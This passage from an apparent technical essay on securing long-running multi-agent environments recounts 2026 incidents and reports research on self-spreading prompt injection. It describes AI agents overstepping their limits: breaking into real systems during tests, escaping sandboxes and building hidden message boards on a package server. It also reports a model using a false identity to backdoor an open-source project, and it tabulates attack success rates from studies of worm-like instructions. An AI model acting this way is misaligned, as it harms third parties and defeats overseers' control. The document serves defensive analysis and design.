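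Egress rules also fail when the operator believes a connection is closed and never checks. This happened before the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The models' instructions wrongly said they were offline. They were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a test network and find hidden text.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and found a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It broke in, took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the system was real, but it didn't stop.

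Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. In the test network, it found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published a malicious package on PyPI under that name, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One was a scanner that a security company used to check packages for malware. The package sent the security company's credentials from the scanner to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and Mythos 5 used them to get into more of that company's systems. The scanner ran strangers' programs, held credentials and could send traffic out, which is a version of the trifecta with hostile code in place of hostile text.

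Early in that run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

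The six runs involved were about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic reviewed. That rate isn't a measure of how likely a model is to misuse an open connection, because the total includes runs that had no open connection and so could not have produced such an incident. The share of runs with an open connection in which the model attacked a real system would be more useful, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of runs that had one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

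Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of outside testers. By default, a sandbox should be able to connect only to the model's own API, and the API keys should be kept outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this before every evaluation and have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They should also check that each exercise can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

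The instructions should read "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first wording still clearly prohibits access if someone has left a connection open, whereas the second becomes false and the model may treat the internet access as part of the exercise, as it did in these incidents. For its own evaluations, Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries aggressively to escape.

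The town's operator would have to repeat such checks for as long as the town runs, because an update or a changed setting can open a route months after the first test. Each day, a small program in each sandbox could try to reach an outside address and look up an outside domain name, and alert the operator if either attempt succeeds.

### Agents with deliberate internet access

Checking that a connection is closed doesn't help when the operator opened it on purpose. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

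The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case. The model spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor into a real open-source project. When someone challenged it, it used a false second identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's Git history.

Open-source projects invite contributions from strangers, so a firewall that allows an agent to contribute can't distinguish an honest change from a backdoor. For evaluations that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its declared task. Detection depends on a monitor interpreting the task correctly, so it is a weaker guarantee than closing the connection.

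In November 2026 OpenAI described a model that looked for another route when its proxy failed. The firewall should refuse every connection that doesn't go through the proxy, even when the proxy is down, so that such a search can't succeed. A command for reporting that a task can't be done would also give the agent an alternative to searching.

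## How a shared package server became a message board and a way out

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing turned an internal software server into a message board, used the server to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. They exploited several unknown flaws, but they needed none to build the first message board, which they made with the access OpenAI had given them to install software.

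### The boundary OpenAI intended

OpenAI ran each agent in a separate container with a shell, Python and, for some tasks, a browser. It controlled network access from outside the container, with rules that varied by task. According to OpenAI (2026), agents in the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in could use the network only to install software packages through an internal server. Agents on some other tasks could also fetch web pages through a service called WebCache. Most agents were supposed to work alone, with no way to contact one another.

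The internal server ran Artifactory, from the software company JFrog. According to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, when a program requests a package the server hasn't stored, the server downloads it from a public registry, stores a copy and passes the package on. It uses the stored copy for later requests. The agents' containers therefore never had to contact a public registry themselves.

This resembles the design in which each agent has a shell in its sandbox and a command API at the border, except that the border here was a package server, Artifactory. OpenAI wanted agents to use it to install packages, but they could also send it requests to upload files, browse folders and renew login tokens.

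### What made the server useful to the agents

Agents could write to the server partly because of how it stores packages. JFrog explains that Artifactory saves a new package before delivering it, so a user who requests one needs permission to add files. A user with read-only permission can get only packages already in the store. JFrog says the permission to add files this way doesn't let users put their own files in the store, but the agents later found ways to leave text there.

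OpenAI also gave the agents a shared credential, so the server couldn't use their logins to tell them apart or hide one agent's files from another. Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that agents could see which packages others had fetched even before any of them tried to communicate.

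Finally, the server had internet access to download packages. An agent that could choose where the server sent its requests would have internet access too, even if its own container blocked it. The server would be a confused deputy, like the agent Ash when it used its owner's permissions for strangers.

These properties were much worse together than any one of them alone. If each agent had used private storage, other agents would not have seen its notes. Without internet access on the server, agents could still have exchanged messages, but taking control of the server would not have given them a direct way out.

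### From a note to administrator rights

The trouble began with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server.

On 12 May, an agent with a similar task needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It thought the note would probably fail. The next day, other agents found such notes while exploring the server and began adding their own requests.

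By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the board. They exploited a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a user make a server send requests to addresses it should not contact. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in July did not know about the board.

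On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. An old component for renewing login tokens accepted a forged token and returned a valid one with administrator rights. Starting the attack required an ordinary login, which the shared credential provided. The agents then created administrator accounts and installed plugins that could run commands on the server.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June because agents were scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. They decided the test didn't need to stop, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. Because the test measured hacking ability, staff may have found it hard to tell an attack on the surrounding systems from the exercise.

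The agents kept using the server heavily until late on 4 July, when it stopped working under the load.

### A repair that lasted less than two days

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised accounts and plugins and took the server offline. They brought a rebuilt server online early the next day. They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable components and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a side effect.

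Removing the credential did not separate the agents, because the rebuilt server accepted some requests without a login. It could also still reach the internet. Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after it came online, agents made it contact an outside website again.

Later that day the agents also had a new message board. They created directories on the server and used the directory names as messages, instead of writing notes in files. METR says the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to do this. The agent that started the main board had found its task impossible and asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

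Directory names are short, but the agents could create as many directories as they liked. They shared about 6,000 files by splitting each into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posting each piece as a directory name. Limiting the length of names therefore gives little protection unless the number of names is also limited.

METR also describes a smaller message board from the same day that did not depend on creating directories. Agents left messages by asking the server for discussion pages with made-up names on a software hosting site. The server stored the requested names, and other agents could read them.

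### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access on the virtual machine that held their test sandboxes. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory.

Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public without a login. They used it to relay requests and run attacks from outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July, an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

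The next day, agents used such credentials to upload datasets that exploited flaws in the servers Hugging Face uses to process data. One flaw, in how the servers handled a file format, let the agents read files on them, including more credentials. Another, in how the servers handled templates, let the agents run commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to controlling several of Hugging Face's clusters. They ran code on a total of 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, hoping to find solutions to their tests or learn how OpenAI scored them.

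The agents also used Hugging Face itself as a communication channel. They placed commands in a public dataset, and a script on each compromised server collected them and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

On 13 July, agents took over Artifactory again through a flaw in how it processed Ruby packages. They stole the key that the server used to sign login tokens, which let them make their own administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model, which had played no part in the theft, found the stolen key material in a part of the server's store that anyone could read. They used it to regain administrator access.

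OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and this time the company began stopping the tests. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI connected the break-in to its tests on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

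### Whether faster patching would have been enough

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that how quickly a company fixes flaws is now the leading factor in security. It points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched server less than two days after the incident's first security event.

JFrog sells the server and has a commercial reason to stress how quickly it fixes flaws, but fast patching has limits. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the repair, and they then exploited previously unknown flaws. No patch would have removed the message board that agents built in May, because the server's upload function was working normally. JFrog partly concedes this by warning that agents can use a leftover upload credential as shared memory.

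### How far the case generalises

Several conditions made the break-in more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full capabilities. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as 898 exercises in turning real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Some had budgets large enough to run for days.

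Many of the exercises may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often the longer they worked.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products could cut the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, but the reduction suggests that the same model would be far less dangerous in normal use.

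The reduction is less reassuring about the message board, because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, not notes left on a server. A single agent can start a board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. Even rare behaviour is likely to appear at that scale.

The offensive tasks also help explain the break-in more than they explain the message board. The agents that left the first files and notes in May were working on a spreadsheet and a protein database, and their only difficulty was a file they couldn't get, which is a common problem in any environment that runs for months.

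### What OpenAI changed

From 20 July, OpenAI required every run in this research environment to use a small virtual machine. At first it denied all outbound network traffic. It also blocked access to Artifactory and later removed the server from the environment.

OpenAI has since described longer-term rules that bar high-risk agents from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that particular tasks need. The sandbox and the cluster around it have separate network controls, so a failure in one set should not let an agent escape. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

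The virtual machines should make it harder for agents to escape their sandboxes, as two did on 9 July, but they would not have prevented the message boards. Removing the server closed that channel but also removed a convenient way to install software. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls had slowed research.

### What a narrow install command might have prevented

OpenAI could have let agents install software without giving them access to the whole server. The argument below is inference, since nobody has repeated the tests with a different interface.

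Suppose agents have a single command, `install(package, version)`. A small program outside the sandboxes receives each request and identifies the agent by a credential unique to that agent. If the name and version are on an approved list, the program copies the package into the agent's sandbox. The agent never sees the credential and has no other connection to the package server.

The operator would also have to fill the server with the approved packages in advance and then cut off its internet access. Otherwise the first installation of each package would add it to the shared store, and the command would not be read-only. If the list included 1,000 packages that nobody had fetched yet, and agents could tell from the speed of an installation whether a package was already in the store, an agent could leave a message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, by fetching some packages and not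 others. The note of 12 May would fit, but only one agent could read it, because testing all the packages would add them all to the store.

The table shows how the command, with a store filled in advance, would probably have affected each step.

| Step | What the agents relied on | Probable effect of the install command |
|---|---|---|
| First note, 12 May | Uploading and browsing files | Blocks it, because agents can do neither |
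| Internet access, 26 May | Making the server send requests elsewhere | Blocks it, because agents can't supply an address and the server is offline |
| Administrator rights, 26 June | The shared login and a flaw in token renewal | Blocks it, unless agents can reach the server another way |
| Outage, 4 July | Heavy traffic | Doesn't prevent it without a limit on installations |
| New boards, 8 July | Directory names and requests for made-up pages | Blocks them, because only listed names reach the server |
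| Root access outside the sandbox, 9 July | Weaknesses in the sandbox | Has no effect |
| Second takeover of the server, 13 July | A flaw in package processing | Makes it harder but may not prevent it |

The break-in at Hugging Face depended on internet access, so the command would have closed the main route the agents used. The agent that was looking for the protein file would have failed its task, which was the right result because OpenAI needed to find out that the file was unavailable.

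In the takeover on 13 July, the agents made Artifactory fetch a harmful package they had prepared, then sent a crafted request that triggered a flaw in the server. The install command would reject both requests, but the server would still have to process approved packages, and a harmful one could exploit a flaw during an ordinary installation. The operator would therefore need to check and approve particular versions, rather than approve everything in a public registry where anyone can publish.

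Separate credentials also depend on the server checking them correctly. *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, September 2026) warned of reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Artifactory. JFrog rates the flaw critical and says it could let someone bypass the login and gain administrator access. Giving each agent its own credential would not protect against such a flaw if agents could contact the server directly. An agent that escaped its sandbox might be able to do so, so the server should accept connections only from the program that carries out the install command.

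The command would not have closed WebCache either. On 26 May, agents with access to this service found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for further internet requests. They did not need a flaw in Artifactory to do this. WebCache needed a narrower interface too, because OpenAI offered it for getting content from the internet, but it also carried requests that changed things on other sites.

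An operator who replaces one shared service should therefore check whether agents can leave messages in any of the others. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes left messages in web addresses stored on a shared index page. In the example town, agents could do the same with a shared download folder or a search tool that displays recent searches. The operator could give each agent its own copy of such a service. If the agents have to share it, the operator should label everything they leave there with its author and limit how much each agent may add.

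## How harmful instructions persist and spread between agents

OpenAI's agents mostly used the notes they left on the package server to ask for help. A note can also contain instructions to save it and pass it on. If agents keep memories, such a note can outlast the original message and spread through ordinary commands for reading, posting and saving notes.

Suppose someone in the example town wants to ruin the smith. On Monday they post a notice on the board, where they claim that the town has voted to stop trading with the smith and ask every member to record the rule and remind the others. The baker reads the notice and records the rule and the request for reminders in its memory file. When the baker rereads the file on Tuesday, the entry is in the baker's own words, and nothing shows that it came from a stranger's notice. The baker posts a reminder under its own name, and the carpenter,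 who has traded with the baker for weeks, records the rule too.

By Wednesday, the boycott will continue even if the author takes down the first notice. The town still has 1,000 coins, no agent has opened another's file, and the server has accepted every command. The agents needed only `look`, `post` and a command for keeping notes, so taking away their shells would not have prevented the boycott.

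### Writing, rereading and passing on

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes this cycle as three events. An agent writes text from an untrusted source into a file, software loads the file into a model's context, perhaps weeks later, and the model then does something consequential, such as sending a message.

Zha and Wang tested the cycle on three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. They found 31 files and other stored records that could carry text back to a model. Lists of scheduled tasks worked better for the attacker than files describing the agent's identity, probably because models treat a task list as work to do now. After one initial message, the instructions passed through three agents in a row on each framework, and from one framework to another, without any further human action.

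On one framework, the researchers then removed permissions. An agent that couldn't send messages kept the instructions but couldn't pass them on, while one that couldn't write files could still pass them on but didn't keep them. Removing both permissions stopped the cycle but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old and complied every time, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would comply.

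Ideas can also spread between agents through persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gave one of six coding agents a cause to promote, with direct messages as its only tool. Another agent counted as infected if its memory file ended up advocating the cause. Concern for whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began work on a whale project. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt a message calling for AI to dominate humans, but some other models did.

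### The AgentWorm experiments

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful instructions take hold, persist and spread between agents on OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues had used. An OpenClaw agent reads instructions from a text file at the start of every session, and it can edit that file by default. The attack gets the agent to add text that makes it carry out a task at each start and send the same text to other agents.

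The text could arrive through a link to a web page, a skill (an add-on package of instructions) from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. The three payloads, which ran at each start, collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further orders from the attacker. A trial succeeded only if the text reached the start-up file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent passed the text on while answering a routine message. The infected agent had up to three attempts at each target, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt.

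Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of five models, three routes and three payloads, or 2,250 in all. Overall, 63% succeeded.

| Model | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% |

The skill route succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. With DeepSeek, allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 54% to 78%.

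In all 90 further trials, the text was still in the start-up file after the researchers restarted the infected agent five times. These trials appear to have used MiniMax, the paper's default model and the easiest to infect. In a separate test of chains of up to five hops, text carried by a skill travelled 4.8 hops on average, compared with 3.0 for text sent directly. Each agent had to write out a direct message again, and the wording weakened along the way, for instance from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion.

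The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands. It blocked the original versions every time, but reworded ones passed the scan, and the attack succeeded in 57% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because agents would have other messages to attend to and people might notice the requests. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

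### Agents that carry instructions without acting on them

Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials but ran the payload in only 48%, because it often refused the command after the restart. It passed the text on in 55% of trials, so some agents that had done no visible harm could still infect others.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether OpenClaw's own controls would stop the cycle. One setting allowed only a few commands for reading files, and another disabled the shell completely. The table combines these two settings because they had the same effect. A third setting ran all of the agent's tools in a Docker container. The figures are averages across four models and exclude Nemotron.

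| Stage | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text saved in the start-up file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Payload run after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Text passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands cut the success rate to zero by the paper's strict measure, because no trial completed all three stages. But the text spread almost as well as before. OpenClaw agents edit files with a separate tool, so they didn't need the shell to change their start-up instructions, and they sent the text to others in ordinary chat messages. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would have seen none and might have concluded that the attack had failed.

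The sandbox prevented lasting infection by discarding file changes at the end of each session. The agent edited a temporary copy of its start-up file, and the next session began with the original. The sandbox did not make the model less susceptible to the message. An agent could still repeat the text to other agents before its session ended, but the experiment didn't measure whether this happened.

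This setup wouldn't work unchanged in a town that runs for months, because the baker needs its memory file and the line about the smith would survive in it. Nightly resets fall short for the same reason.

Few operators seem to restrict commands or turn on the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub, including 36 backups and 14 files from active deployments. None of these 50 files had either control enabled, although 29 of the backups required a login. A login limits who can contact the agent, but it doesn't help when an accepted message contains harmful text. However, people who publish their configuration files may not be typical.

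### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists estimate whether a disease will spread from its reproduction number, the average number of others that each infected individual infects. If an infected agent meets $k$ clean agents and infects each with probability $p$, the number is

$$R = k \times p.$$

Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts. With MiniMax's success rate, $R = 5 \times 0.84 = 4.2$, and with Kimi's it is $5 \times 0.40 = 2$. An outbreak dies out on average if $R$ is below 1, so with five contacts the success rate must be below 20%. In the example town, all nine neighbours read the board, so the threshold falls to about 11%.

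By the same formula, the command restrictions lowered $R$ only from $5 \times 0.76 = 3.8$ to $5 \times 0.70 = 3.5$, counting every agent that passed the text on, whether or not it ran the payload.

This calculation assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, that all those contacts are clean, and that each is equally easy to infect. It also gives each infected agent only one round of contacts. An agent in a persistent environment can go on infecting others until someone cleans it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in a larger model. If someone cleans a share $\gamma$ of infected agents in each round, then early in an outbreak every round multiplies the number infected by

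$$(1 + kp)(1 - \gamma).$$

With five contacts and half the infected agents cleaned each round, the number of infected agents grows if $p$ is above 20%, as in the simple calculation. If operators clean only 5% per round, it grows if $p$ is above about 1%. In a simulated population of 40,000 agents with Kimi's success rate, about 95% end up infected when operators clean 5% per round, and 37% when they clean half. How far an infection spreads in a long-running environment therefore depends heavily on how quickly the operator finds infected agents.

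Harmful instructions can also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that had private memories and no way to message one another. Text passed between them only when their users shared files. In groups of 30 assistants, each one infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but 53% of infected assistants infected nobody. The most infectious 20% caused 69% of the spread. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's 60 time steps. An operator with limited time should therefore check the most widely read notices first.

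Looking at each group of agents separately can be misleading too. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with invented numbers. In the town, the two groups could be frequent posters and agents that mostly read. Each infected poster infects 0.75 other posters and 0.40 readers, while each infected reader infects 0.55 posters and 0.45 other readers:

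$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Within each group the number is below 1, but posters also infect readers, who infect posters in turn. The growth rate for the whole town is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, 1.092, so the outbreak grows by about 9% per generation. If the operator cut all contact between the groups, the largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would die out.

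### How much models can resist

Some models reject such text without help from the interface, as Ash did when it refused to publish the fake update. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, but none succeeded. The agent's prompt told it not to reveal credentials or change its own files in response to an email. The challenge is good evidence that a strong model with clear rules can protect a secret, but it didn't test whether harmless-looking advice could enter the agent's memory.

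Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and they describe the risk as real but currently limited. Warnings helped much less against AgentWorm. In tests with four models, general advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data and never instructions brought it to 53%, and an explicit ban on editing start-up files at a stranger's request brought it to 37%. In many of the failures, the model read the ban and the planted text in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the planted text because its steps were more specific. The two studies used different models and attacks, which could explain part of the difference in results.

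Newer models can be harder to infect without being immune. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 automated test jobs to find text that spread reliably among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. That text reached an average of 38% of assistants across 36 simulated workplaces and social groups. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, without having found text that met their standard.

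Those attacks used an outside service that inserted a fresh copy of the text into each file, so blocking network access would have stopped them. A version without the service needed only reading, writing and memory, so network rules could not have stopped it. Tested on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fully infected 21% of assistants. It usually stopped spreading because an assistant left the text out of the next file it wrote.

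### Start-up files that agents can't edit

The operator can make start-up files read-only and install changes separately. Zha and Wang tested this as part of a set of defences on one framework, where it blocked attempts to overwrite files that set the agent's identity and rules. It would also have blocked the step AgentWorm depended on.

The drawback is that agents can't improve their own operating instructions. If the baker learns that it should always confirm large orders, it has to ask the operator to add the rule. This is a minor inconvenience in a town whose basic rules rarely change. But the baker also rereads its memory file every morning, and that file has to stay writable so the baker can keep notes.

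### Labels that record who wrote a memory

The operator can have the server label each entry in a memory file with its source. The server has to do this because the baker's own notes may omit the source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that systems that judge a memory by its content are easy to fool, since a planted claim that sounds confident can earn high trust. Systems that based trust on a memory's origin resisted such attacks better.

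*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested the effects of labels on six models. Each model acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions and came across 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. Without labels, the share of planted items that led to a wrong action ranged from 2% with Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. When the models could see labels but the software didn't enforce them, the rate fell to 0–1% for four models. It was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick, which often used an untrusted entry when it had no trusted one.

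When the software also refused to act on untrusted entries without the user's approval, no planted items succeeded with five of the models. With Llama, about 5% succeeded, all because the simulated user wrongly approved them.

With no attacker present, the assistants under enforcement completed 86% of requests correctly without the user's help, whichever model they ran on. This was 3 to 14 points lower than without enforcement. The user had to confirm each genuine fact from outside once before the assistant could rely on it. Owners in the example town would have much more to confirm, because agents there learn most of what they know from their neighbours. The baker's owner would have to confirm the price of flour, the carpenter's delivery date and every other fact the baker wanted to act on. The operator could reduce this burden by requiring approval only for large payments and for rules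 that affect other agents.

Labels can also make good memories less useful. When Motwani's software merged a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject, it treated the result as untrusted, and cautious models asked the user the same question again. Keeping the two kinds of entry separate solved this. Motwani's attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

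In a shared environment, messages also have to carry source labels. If the baker posts a reminder based on a stranger's notice, a label that names only the baker makes the stranger's claim look more trustworthy. The server could add the original source to the post, but only if it can tell which memory the baker used.

### Fixed formats and reduced powers

Zha and Wang's defence stores new memories in a separate area that the agent doesn't load automatically. The software moves an entry into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, has limited scope and authority, and carries an expiry date. "Flour, 8 coins, until Friday" could pass, but a general rule about the smith would not. Typed messages, such as the price forms suggested earlier for the notice board, work in a similar way because they have no room for a request to repeat the message.

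Fixed formats for memory would also limit what agents could learn. The baker couldn't record that the carpenter delivers late in wet weather unless the operator had created a field for it. A fixed format also can't detect false information, since a false bank account number has the same format as a real one. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread an attack over several harmless-looking items, which the agent saved as its user's preferences. Each item could have fitted a field for preferences, but together they later made it seem reasonable to publish private data.

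Zha and Wang's defence also reduces an agent's powers after it reads untrusted text. The agent may still summarise or analyse, but it can't send messages or change lasting files without approval until the software clears its context. In the town, the baker would lose the ability to post as soon as it read the board, which would rule out most ordinary conversation.

Zha and Wang found that the defences together blocked every attack they had demonstrated on that framework. They report that normal work continued, but give no figures for completed tasks or delays. They also prove that no planted text can complete the cycle of writing, rereading and acting, provided the software controls every relevant read and every risky action. A command API makes this control easier because the server carries out all those reads and actions. With a shell, an agent's script could copy a file without its label,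 so the operating system would need to keep track of such copies.

### Delays and expiry dates

Delaying the use of new notes in memory gives the operator time to find planted ones. If the operator finds 10% of the remaining planted notes each day, they will find about half of them during a seven-day delay, since $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$. But the baker would also have to wait a week to use an honest tip, and the delay doesn't stop an agent from repeating a message immediately.

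Expiry limits how long a planted note can stay in memory before something triggers it. In Motwani's tests, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. This also removed genuine facts. With the defence, three models lacked a needed detail in 1% to 4% of requests, which had never happened without it. Expiry works poorly against text that agents keep copying, because one agent's copy may be new when another's expires. The software should therefore give every copy the original's expiry date.

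### Restoring from a clean copy

If the operator wipes all ten memory files but leaves one reminder on the board, the rumour can return the next morning. *Share-Borne AI Virus* likewise reports that shared files can reinfect an assistant after its memory has been reset. Matsuoka's list of what to restore also includes start-up instructions, installed skills and any stored text that agents retrieve, and the operator should also replace passwords that an infected agent could have used. The operator would have to stop the town while restoring everything, or a missed agent could infect the others again.

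Labels allow a more selective repair. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the models had saved stayed in memory, because the models' notes didn't record a source. With labels, the software removed them all. However, Motwani labelled notes by session and didn't measure how many genuine memories the software also removed. If the baker had noted a debt to the miller in the same session as the rule about the smith, this repair could have erased the note about the debt too.
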